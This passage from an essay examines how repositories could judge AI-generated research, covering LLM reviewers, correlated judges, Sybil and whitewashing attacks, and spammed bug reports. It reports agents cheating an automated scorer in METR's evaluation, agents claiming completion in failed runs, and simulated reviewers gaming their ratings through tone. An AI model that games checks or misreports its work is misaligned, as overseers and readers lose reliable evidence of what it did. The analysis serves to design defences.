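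Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier methods did best, with 67 per cent reaching the higher mark and 82 per cent the lower one. The least successful trick was to compare the invented method only with convenient alternatives. Even so, 32 per cent of those papers reached the higher mark, about the same share as among real submissions.

The AI reviewers sometimes flagged problems in a paper and approved it anyway. o3 raised integrity concerns about 38 per cent of the papers with extraordinary improvements, then gave a third of those it flagged a passing score. o4-mini raised concerns about fewer than 5 per cent and passed all the papers it flagged. Someone who reads only the scores would miss these concerns, so a repository should at least withhold a flagged paper until someone has investigated the concern.

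Jiang and colleagues asked the reviewers to look for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 invented ones. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share reaching the higher pass mark also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best detector, o3, flagged 82 per cent of the invented papers and 45 per cent of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If one submission in ten were fabricated, a flag would raise the probability of fabrication from 10 to 17 per cent, which is enough to justify checking the paper more closely but not to accuse anyone of fabrication.

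These reviewers saw only the text. A reviewer with access to the code would have found no experiments to rerun. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the problem has also appeared in papers that weren't deliberate fakes. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had people read manuscripts by autonomous research systems. The readers found fabricated or unsupported claims in papers that had already passed automated review.

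### A tournament with an AI judge

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project takes more precautions in its contest between AI-written and published economics papers. The judge doesn't know which are which and sees each pair in both orders, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Showing both orders guards against favoring a paper for its position. In a small example from the aiXiv experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred all ten revised papers when they came second but only eight when they came first.

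As a further precaution, *Project APE* uses eleven models from seven providers to rank ideas, review papers, audit code and judge the tournament, and no model evaluates its own work. It also uses real public data and forbids simulated results.

The judge can't tell from any of this whether a regression is right. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), by the project's founder, David Yanagizawa-Drott, and Olaf Willner, tested programs that inspect a paper's data and code. The errors were planted, so the researchers knew exactly how many there were to find. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the verifiers detected nearly all the planted failures to run the code when they had the execution logs, but fewer of the inconsistencies between the paper and the code. A project can learn more about what its checks miss from a test like this than from another round of the tournament.

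Zampa uses tournament results to ask whether agents do better on topics that the economics literature already covers well. If papers on familiar topics win more often, the agents may be better at those topics, or the judge may prefer those topics. Checking the papers' results could separate the two explanations.

### Nine judges worth two

Adding more judges seems an obvious way to make AI review more reliable, but it helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's score contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *c*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

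(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

With *m* judges whose errors were unrelated, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if the correlation between them, *c*, is 0, and to one if *c* is 1. At a correlation of 0.44, they are equivalent to 9/4.52, or about two. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges, *m*, approaches 1/*c*, so a thousand judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

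*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. In a separate task, the models chose the better of two responses and were equivalent to 2.0, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

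In the sentence test, the panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving better judges more weight recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

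Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never all be wrong together.

The models' errors could be more or less similar when judging papers than when comparing two sentences. The questions also came from a collection chosen partly because people disagree about many of them. But three of aiXiv's five judges were also on Kohli's panel, and five judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to just under two independent judges.

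Averaging also can't remove a mistake that every judge makes. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if reviewers judge independently, the panel's average score settles quickly towards a stable value as the panel grows. If the reviewers all find an invented paper convincing, that value is above the pass mark, and a larger panel will accept the paper more consistently.

To get more evidence from a panel of AI reviewers, a repository has to add checks that fail in different ways. Gusev and Bernal Neira used one developer's models to check work by another's, which they say reduces the correlation between the models' errors but doesn't remove it. A formal proof, a rerun or a human review is likely to add more than a tenth language model. A reputation score should count nine favourable AI reviews as about two independent ones, or as little more than one if they come from copies of the same model.

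### Keeping score of the reviewers

A repository could also give reviewers reputations, so that a careful one counts for more than one who skims. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, simulated this with real ICLR submissions. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played six reviewers with different characters, including an expert, a skimmer and a bluffer who sounds confident after reading only part of a paper. It also played the area chair, who decides which papers to accept. The chair rated the three reviews of each paper, and the best reviewer gained 100 points while the worst lost 100. (Standard Elo would have adjusted the amount for the reviewers' existing ratings.)

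Each version of the simulation covered 60 papers. The chair made the right decision on 33 when nobody could see the ratings, on 40 when only the chair could, and on 42 when the reviewers could see them as well. The expert rose to the top of the ratings, and the skimmer fell.

These gains are smaller than they look. The published precision and recall imply that only 22 of the 60 papers deserved acceptance, so a chair who rejected every paper would have been right on 38 of them. The difference between 40 and 42 could also easily be due to chance.

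Once the reviewers could see their ratings, the bluffer and a habitually harsh critic won back some of their lost points, mostly by changing their tone, confidence or choice of criticisms rather than by reading more carefully. The chair accepted 14 of the 22 deserving papers, down from 19 when reviewers couldn't see their ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers were learning to write in the style the chair preferred.

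That was possible because the ratings depended on the chair's opinion of each review. A repository could instead ask reviewers for the probability that a claim would replicate, and compute their Brier scores once laboratories had tested it. A confident tone would then not improve a reviewer's score. These scores would take months to accumulate, but the repository could get some sooner by mixing in old claims whose outcomes it already knows, provided the models hadn't seen those outcomes in training.

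### When the check itself can be fooled

Outcome evidence has a related problem if a program decides what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

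An automated scorer usually checks the final output, so it is hard to distinguish a trick that satisfies the scorer from honest success without reading how the agent got there. The agent's own report is not much help. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents complete scientific workflows to carry out. Three quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code, one of the programs used to operate the agents, ended with a message saying that the work was complete.

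A check can also be wrong without anyone cheating. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents that built a program to certify lower bounds for optimization problems, and the agents first reported success on 269 of 289. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the original certificates still passed, and a new attempt certified 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the evidence for them was invalid. A reputation system that had recorded the first count would have had to correct the producer's record, which it could do only if it had kept the certificates as well as the total.

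Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. The sample can be fairly small. If experts examined 50 accepted claims and found five wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 22 per cent. That range is wide, but readers can learn far more from it than from the number of AI reviewers who approved.

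### Research that no experiment can settle

An audit like this needs experts who can tell whether a claim is right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that this is hard even in principle for part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this research is empirical, and experiments give researchers some feedback on whether an idea works. Other work is conceptual, such as arguing about whether a capable system would hide its aims during training, or what a good safety argument would have to include. Neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle much of this conceptual work, so people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking it through.

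A repository could still collect reviews and votes on conceptual papers, but there would be no later outcomes to compare them with. The reviews and votes alone wouldn't show whether a reviewer was too lenient, or whether nine models that rated an argument highly had all missed the same flaw. An agent's record of a thousand correct proofs would be some evidence that it reasons carefully, but much weaker evidence that its assumptions are sensible, because someone else often chose the question and Lean checked only what followed from it.

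## Whose reputation is it when the producer is an AI agent?

A record of a thousand proofs has to belong to someone or something. A human researcher's record clearly belongs to the researcher, because the name, the skills and the career all come with one person. Tern's record is harder to assign because Tern has separable parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The harness runs the loop in which the model plans a step, acts and observes the result. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. The company behind Tern rents the model, wrote the harness and scaffold itself, and posts results through an account that took minutes to open. It can replace the model, the software or the account and keep the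 others.

So the repository could attach Tern's record to at least five things:

| Holder of the record | What makes the record stale | How an operator sheds it | Who feels a falling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (a developer's whole product line) | Each new version | Switching to another developer | The developer and everyone else who uses the model |
| Model version | Little, while the developer leaves it alone | Upgrading | The developer, until the next version |
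| Agent (a version with its prompts, tools and memory) | Any edit to those parts | Rebuilding or renaming the agent | The operator, if customers know the agent by name |
| Account or key | A new agent, or a new owner, behind the same name | Opening another account | The account's owner, up to the cost of replacing it |
| Operator | New staff, methods or agents | Closing the company and founding another | The people who own it |

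Attaching the record to the base model would remove almost all of the operator's reason to take care. In the earlier example, skipping a $200 check cost Tern's operator an expected $500 in lost business. If 400 companies use the same model, share one score, and split that loss equally, the operator's share is $1.25. Attaching the record to the operator restores the incentive, but a company with one excellent agent and one poor one then gets a single score that doesn't accurately describe either agent.

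Unlike human scientists, AI agents can be copied. If the company starts a thousand copies of Tern, readers can reasonably apply Tern's record to all of them, because it predicts each copy's results about as well as Tern's own. But if every copy also inherits Tern's voting weight, the company has a thousand votes, all prone to the same mistakes. Reputation systems should therefore base predictions on the agent's record but assign votes and penalties to the operator. A repository can do both by logging the model, version, agent, account and operator with every result. Finding out whether two accounts really have different operators is harder.

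### Telling one operator from a thousand

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can do little about this by itself. In his model, members know one another only through messages, and no central authority vouches for anyone. Two accounts can directly prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

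An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass for ρ members. If the repository sets a puzzle that a student's laptop can solve in an hour, a company with 10,000 times the computing power can register 10,000 accounts. The repository also has to test every account at the same time, because otherwise one computer can solve the puzzles one after another and register any number of accounts.

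Letting existing members vouch for new ones does little to stop an attacker from opening many accounts. If an account needs five vouchers, an attacker who already holds five accounts can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with a single laptop can get extra accounts if the honest members do their checks at different times. It can divide 100 honest members into twenty groups of five and present a different name to each group, which gives it twenty accounts with five vouchers each.

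Without an authority, a network needs members with nearly equal resources, checks that everyone carries out simultaneously, and a rule that each newcomer be vouched for by more members than there are attackers. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions. AI-generated science seems especially unlikely to meet them, because its operators range from students to companies with data centres and new accounts arrive all the time.

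The result allows for an authority, and many systems implicitly depend on one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates them. A proposed change to the addressing system threatened that protection. A repository that accepts only university email addresses similarly relies on universities not to give one person several addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity.

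### Scoring rules that extra accounts can't exploit

Instead of counting operators, a repository might look for a scoring rule under which extra accounts are useless. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric rule has this property, except trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if, like a vote count or a plain average, it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming members doesn't change their scores.

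To see why, suppose Plover has the highest score in a network and Tern's operator wants to match it. The operator creates a fake copy of every account, including Plover's, and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric rule must score them identically, so the fake Plover ties with the real one. According to *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

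A rule can avoid this problem by measuring trust from a fixed starting point, such as a member whom the repository already trusts. Nobody in the real half has rated anyone in the fake half, so no trust reaches the fake half. EigenTrust's pre-trusted list and Anduin's known providers both work this way. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind resist Sybils, but a trusted starting point doesn't guarantee resistance. Prost notes, for example, that EigenTrust is not Sybil-proof.

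A rule's guarantee also depends on what "resist" means. Loiseau distinguishes rules that stop an attacker from raising its own score from stricter ones that also stop it from improving its rank. A maximum-flow rule, like the basic version of Anduin, meets only the weaker standard. Suppose the trusted member gives Tern 3 units of trust and Heron 2, and Tern passes 2 of its units on to Heron. Heron's score is 4 and Tern's is 3. If Tern withdraws its trust in Heron, Heron drops to 2 and Tern ranks first, though its own score hasn't changed. PathRank, which scores members by the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, meets both standards. It does so by ignoring all other chains, so a member with fifty good endorsements may rank no higher than a member with one.

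Later research has tested how widely these limits apply. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that a separate impossibility result, for networks whose members do work for one another, does not hold under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's gain. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in building a system that is general, resists Sybils and needs no trusted party, and describes its own design as Sybil-tolerant.

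These theorems concern members' ratings of one another. If a repository counts only measurements from laboratories it knows, those laboratories are the trusted starting point, and operators can't create successful measurements by opening extra accounts. They can still use extra accounts to keep unsuccessful measurements off their record.

### Starting again under a new name

The beta score starts newcomers at 0.5, so an operator can whitewash repeatedly by replacing an agent's name whenever its score drops below that. If the agent is right 30 per cent of the time, the operator will use about forty names over a hundred tested results. The agent's current name will never show a score below 0.5, although 70 of the results will be wrong.

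The repository can stop this by starting newcomers at zero, for example with two imaginary failures and no imaginary successes. No score is lower than that, so a new name brings no immediate gain. But the rule also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Tern, with six successes in nine tests, would score 0.55. A new agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would need about five tested results to overtake it, which would take twenty months if laboratories tested one result at a time and spent four months on each. If laboratories pick their tests from the top of the list, they may never test the new agent.

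A zero start also leaves operators one reason to change names. Suppose an agent has 30 successes in 100, and its operator then fixes a serious fault, so that four of the next five results hold up. The agent would now score 0.32 under its old name but 0.57 under a new one. An operator that has really improved its agent therefore has an honest reason to change names, as whitewashers do. Severe penalties also strengthen the dishonest motive because, as Prost points out, the larger the penalty for a bad result, the more an operator gains by abandoning the name.

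Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that, in one standard setting, even a cleverer rule can do little to spare honest newcomers. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what any name has done before.

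Cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Everybody will still cooperate if any cheating would make the whole community stop cooperating forever, but then one mistake or one vandal is enough to end cooperation.

The arrangement that survives is for newcomers to pay dues. Veterans cheat them some of the time, newcomers put up with it, and starting again is never worth the trouble. The average payoff per round is then

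1 − α/(2 − α),

against 1 with permanent names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community loses about 5 per cent of the benefits of cooperation. If a quarter leave, it loses 14 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. In a repository, the dues would be a low place in the list and a long wait for a test. The cost rises with turnover, which could be high among agents that operators rebuild every few months.

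The proof covers only how reputation affects incentives. Players in the model choose how to behave, and everyone immediately sees what they did. Tern's operator can choose to run a check, but it doesn't control whether the oxide works, and the outcome may take months to arrive or never arrive. A repository would have some reason to doubt new agents even if names were permanent, because it wouldn't yet know how good they were.

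Friedman and Resnick also consider a registration fee, which lets the community trust newcomers immediately, but the same fee matters more to some people than to others. In one of their examples, a tenth of the players leave each round and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating once brings in an extra point, so a fee that deters rich players from cheating must be worth more than one point to them, and therefore more than 100 points to a poor player. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in the whole game, and so stays out. A fee that would deter a large AI company from discarding an account would likewise exclude most students.

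Operators can also buy an account with a good reputation instead of building one. The buyer of Heron's account would get its record of nine successes in ten without Heron's methods, and readers would judge the buyer's agent by Heron's record. But Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name gives even an owner who is about to quit a reason to protect its reputation.

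### Does a new version inherit the old one's record?

An agent can also change completely while its name, account and owner stay the same. Suppose laboratories have upheld 900 of an agent's 1,000 tested results, and the operator then moves it to a new version of the language model. If the repository gives the old results a tenth of their original weight, the new version starts with 90 successes in 100. The score falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, but it rests on less evidence, as with Johnson's idle agents.

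The weight matters most if the new version is worse. Here is the score of a version that is right only 60 per cent of the time:

| Weight on old results | At release | After 20 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| One tenth | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Discarding the old record looks best here only because the example assumes that the update made the agent worse. If the new version were as good as the old one, starting it at 0.50 would throw away a thousand useful tests.

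Nothing in this arithmetic favours one tenth over any other weight. A justified weight would come from how much updates usually change reliability. Suppose the old version was right a share *q* of the time in *n* tests, and updates typically move reliability up or down by *d* (strictly, *d* is the standard deviation of the change). There are then two sources of doubt about the new version, the limited testing of the old one and the change itself. Together they leave as much uncertainty as a fresh record of *m* tests, where

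*m* = *q*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *d*²).

With 900 successes in 1,000 and typical changes of 3 percentage points, *m* is about 91, so counting the old results at one tenth is roughly right. With typical changes of 10 points, *m* is about 9, and the repository should count the old results at less than a hundredth. The formula is approximate and assumes that updates lower the success rate as often as they raise it, but it lets a repository base the weight on measurements instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

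Measuring *d* requires outcomes from many earlier updates, which could be collected quickly in mathematics but not in materials science. An easier method is to test both versions of the agent on old claims with known outcomes, as with the AI reviewers, provided neither version saw those outcomes in training.

The repository also has to decide what counts as a new version. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so even a minor edit could matter. If every edit made the old record count for less, agents under active development would never build one up. If the operator decides which edits to declare, it will announce a new version only when the old one has a bad record. It could also earn a high score with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one without declaring the change.

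Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, observe that older systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain, so that any change to the code can be detected. So far they have measured the computing resources a prototype uses and run simulations. Such a link would miss changes made outside the agent's code. If Tern's code sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can alter the model without changing the code.

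### Records that don't carry across fields

Moving to a new subject can change an agent's reliability as much as any update. Suppose an agent succeeds in 950 of 1,000 programming tasks and two of ten biology claims. A single beta score for all its work would be 0.94, but its score for biology alone would be 0.25. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single global score makes it easy for an agent to earn trust in one subject and exploit it in another.

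An honest operator could mislead readers in the same way without trying. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. Agents do well at software partly because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly, which also makes the work easy to train on. The same conditions let a record grow quickly, so the longest and best records will tend to come from the subjects where agents are most reliable. Readers will be most tempted to rely on those records in subjects where hardly anyone has tested anything.

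Separate scores for each field solve this, but they make an agent a newcomer every time it enters a new field. A compromise is to use the formula for *m*, with *d* as the typical difference in reliability between two fields. If programming and biology typically differ by 30 percentage points, a thousand programming results count for less than one biology result, so the repository may as well ignore them. For two kinds of catalyst, *d* might be small enough for the repository to carry over much of the record.

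### Binding agents to someone who can answer for them

Most of these tricks work only if the operator can abandon an agent without being traced. A repository could prevent that by accepting only agents that it can trace to a verified person or organisation. Whether it can do so depends on who runs the network. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. In some, one organisation controls every agent and already knows whose they are. In others, several organisations work under agreed rules, which could include operator verification. Open environments have no central authority, which is also the situation in Douceur's proof. The framework lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that its controls need.

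Binding would fix several problems. The operator that used forty names would have one record of 30 successes in 100. A thousand copies of Tern would share one vote. The company would also have a reason to run its validation checks, since a failure would still count against it when it released its next agent. But verifying an organisation is weaker than verifying a person, because one person can found several companies, so the repository would need to know who owns them.

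Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers and people with stigmatised diseases. In science, a postdoctoral researcher whose agent finds an error in a senior professor's paper might not want to report it under a name the professor can look up. Prost warns that if every assessment is signed and permanent, people may withhold the negative ones, which a repository particularly needs. Identity checks also keep out people who lack the right documents or an institution to vouch for them.

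However, a repository can limit each person to one name without learning who they are. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails online because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to give each person one pseudonym that they can't replace. A researcher writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. A trusted intermediary checks that she has never had a pseudonym for this repository, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which certifies the new name when she takes it out. The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not what it is.

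Cryptography can do the same with digital keys. The intermediary could still guess the name by watching for a new account just after her request, so she should wait before using the name. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone has reason to distrust them.

The intermediary still has to know that she is one person. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. This meets two of Douceur's conditions. Everybody has one body, so resources are equal, and nobody can attend two parties if they are held at the same time. World ID, a commercial scheme, scans people's irises instead, which is more convenient but requires people to trust the scanner and the company behind it. Such methods are called proof of personhood.

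For AI agents, proof of personhood limits the number of responsible people but not the number of agents. That suits a repository as long as one person's agents share one vote and their failures all count against that person, since someone may have a good reason to run a thousand agents. It doesn't stop people from renting out their credentials. An operator could pay a thousand strangers to register one agent each, and the agents would appear to have a thousand independent owners.

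Permanent names are also harsh on people who make mistakes. A student whose first agent had a faulty filter would have its failures on her record in every later project. If old results counted for less over time, as they do in Jøsang and Ismail's system, she could recover her reputation without taking a new name, but so could a careless operator who waited long enough.

Binding can't prevent errors that the operator doesn't know how to find. Tern's company may have run every check it could think of before posting the cerium oxide result, and a larger penalty would not have helped it discover that the simulation modeled the material poorly. The papers tested in the SCORE replications carried the names of researchers with careers to lose, and about half of the papers' claims still failed to replicate.

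## What changes when results cost almost nothing to produce?

Binding an agent to its operator encourages care only if somebody checks enough of the agent's results, which gets harder as results become easier to produce. Suppose laboratories can test 100 of a repository's claims each month. If people post 1,000 claims a month, the laboratories can test one in ten. If agents post 100,000 and testing doesn't speed up, that share falls to one in a thousand, and readers have to judge the rest mostly by the producers' records.

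### Checking a sample

A random sample can still show how reliable an agent is. If an agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that *n* randomly chosen results all hold up is 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So a tester must check 299 results without finding a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 10 per cent takes 29 tests, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

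These numbers are about the same whether the agent has posted ten thousand results or a million, so sampling can still work when results take little effort to produce. But a good agent will often miss the standard. One that is wrong once in 200 results has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 299 tests in a row. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests, and the same agent would pass it about 32 per cent of the time. Sampling also misses most of the errors. If this agent has posted 10,000 results, about 50 are wrong, and 299 tests will typically find one or two of them.

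When a program can do the testing, 299 tests may take a day. A laboratory that spends four months on each oxide would need about a century, and the operator would have replaced the agent's language model many times by then. If updates typically change the error rate by one percentage point, 299 tests of the old version would count as roughly 74 tests of the new one under the formula for inherited records. If nobody knows how much updates matter, a cautious reader has to start again from zero.

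### When a false result pays

Suppose a false result earns its producer *g* if nobody checks it, a checker catches it with probability *q*, and getting caught costs the producer *L*. Cheating then pays on average if

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *L*.

If the repository checks half of its claims, a loss *L* slightly larger than the gain *g* is enough to deter false results. If it checks 1 per cent, *L* must exceed 99 times *g*, so a false result worth $100 requires a penalty of more than $9,900.

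A repository can't set the penalty as high as it likes. An operator that can whitewash never loses more than it would cost to build a new identity of the same standing. If that costs $500, then $500 is the most the operator can lose, and the repository has to check more than one in six of the claims worth $100. (Staking, in which producers deposit money that they forfeit if a claim fails, is one way to raise the limit.)

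When results are cheap to produce, a good record is cheap to build. Suppose an agent posts 98 correct but trivial results about well-known catalysts, at a dollar each. Laboratories confirm them all, and its beta score reaches 0.99. It then posts a false claim about a valuable new catalyst. If a laboratory exposes the claim, the score drops only to 0.98, so the agent keeps nearly all of the reputation its operator spent $98 to build. The agent could keep posting 99 trivial results for every false one and hold its score at about 0.99, even if laboratories tested every result.

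Some of the attackers in the MiniRep experiments built up a record and then exploited it in this way. A participant on a forum for Python programmers also warned, in the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, that users and bots could post generated answers to gain reputation and later use it for spam.

A repository can make this harder by giving trivial results little weight in the score and by checking claims more often when more is at stake. If it checks half of the claims worth $1,000 and 1 per cent of those worth $1, it can deter cheating as long as anyone caught would lose just over $1,000 for the first kind and just over $99 for the second. Readers can apply a similar test and not accept a record that cost $98 to build as security for a claim worth $1,000.

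### A hundred attempts and five successes

An honest agent can also fill a repository with false results by trying many things and posting what worked. In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if data at least that striking would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. If an agent tests 100 catalyst additives that do nothing, it will get five significant results on average, and its chance of getting at least one is 99.4 per cent.

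If the agent posts those five results with their code and data, anyone who reruns the code will get the same numbers, so all five pass reproduction. Replication is a much better filter because it uses new data, and each useless additive has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again.

Human researchers do the same thing, but each attempt used to take them days of work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ran hundreds of experiments within six days. When attempts take so little work, it also makes sense to try less promising ideas. Suppose the tests detect 80 per cent of real effects and give a false positive for 5 per cent of wrong ideas. If one idea in ten is right, 1,000 tests will produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If only one in a hundred is right, they will produce eight true positives and about 50 false ones.

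A reader who knows how many attempts there were can allow for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of attempts. With 100 additives, each result has to pass a threshold of 0.05 per cent, and the chance that any useless one passes is then under 5 per cent. An agent that tests 100 useless additives has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one result that would occur by luck only once in a hundred tests. A reader who sees that result without the number of attempts can easily mistake it for strong evidence.

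A repository should require operators to register every test before they run it and then report the result. If failed attempts lowered an agent's score, honest operators would stop registering them. An agent that tests 100 additives and correctly reports that 95 had no effect has done good work, so only claims that turn out to be wrong should lower its score.

Operators could still run tests in private and register only those that worked. The repository can guard against that by withholding some data and running the registered analysis on it. A lucky result still has a 5 per cent chance of passing this second test, so the repository must also count how often each operator uses the withheld data.

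### Flooding a conference

In some circumstances a bad paper can help its author by being rejected. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this "denominator gaming". Suppose a conference always accepts about a quarter of its submissions. If it receives four papers, it accepts one. If somebody adds eight hopeless papers, it has twelve and accepts three, all of them from the original four. With *N*<sub>h</sub> genuine papers, *N*<sub>a</sub> hopeless ones and a fixed acceptance rate α, the genuine papers get in at a rate of

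α × (1 + *N*<sub>a</sub>/*N*<sub>h</sub>).

The argument depends on conferences keeping their acceptance rates steady, and many do. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from about 6,700 in 2019 to more than 30,000 in 2025. From 2021 to 2025 its acceptance rate averaged 25.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. However, the new papers may have been about as good as the old ones, and a committee with a fixed standard would then also have accepted a steady share. The figures therefore don't show that a committee would lower its standard if it received many more bad papers. Shan and colleagues present denominator gaming as a possible threat and report no cases of it.

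Submitting hopeless papers would also be an inefficient way to get a genuine one accepted. At a conference that accepts 25 per cent of submissions, adding 2,000 hopeless papers to 10,000 genuine ones would raise the acceptance rate for genuine papers to 30 per cent. That is 500 more acceptances, but a group with ten genuine papers in the pool could expect only half of one. An organisation with hundreds of papers in the pool, such as a paper mill, would have more to gain. Most of the burden would fall on the reviewers, who, at four reviews per paper, would have to write 8,000 reviews of papers that nobody meant to publish.

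Shan and colleagues' most direct defence is to set a range for the number of acceptances in advance, so that extra submissions can't raise it. The conference would have to turn away good papers in an unusually good year. A fee for each submission, which the AI conference IJCAI adopted for 2026, makes mass submission expensive but is hard on researchers with little funding. Shan and colleagues also suggest a reputation system in which newcomers need an endorsement from an established author, and everyone listed on a fraudulent paper loses standing. They have little confidence in programs that detect AI-written text, because these wrongly flag too many honest authors and paraphrasing tools can fool them.

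Reputation scores that depend on rank have the same weakness. An agent in 50th place out of 100 moves into the top 5 per cent if its operator opens 1,000 accounts that rank below it. The new accounts don't change the share of the agent's results that hold up.

### A ban at Stack Overflow

Answers that took little effort to produce became a problem for Stack Overflow within days of ChatGPT's release. Users had posted thousands of generated answers, and to check each one, someone who knew the subject would have had to read it in detail, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. The site banned all generated answers in December 2022. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators said ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low.

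When Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers in 2022, they in effect gave ChatGPT a reputation score and applied it to every answer, including the correct ones. This is sensible when reading each answer takes too long. But the score was based on the ChatGPT of that year, and a ban gives the site no new evidence about later models.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content, found that answers received more up-votes after the ban, while users posted fewer questions and answers. There also seemed to be fewer first-time contributors. The increase in up-votes doesn't show that answers were more often correct. In the study's experiment with 440 people, contributors did more to signal their knowledge when AI-generated content was restricted, and voters on Stack Overflow may have been responding to such signals.

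### Curl's two floods

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog how AI changed the security reports the project receives. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and for years more than 15 per cent of the reports proved real. In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent as people sent reports that a language model had made up.

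*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg described what he had tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. One report that wasted a lot of his time described a function that did not exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool.

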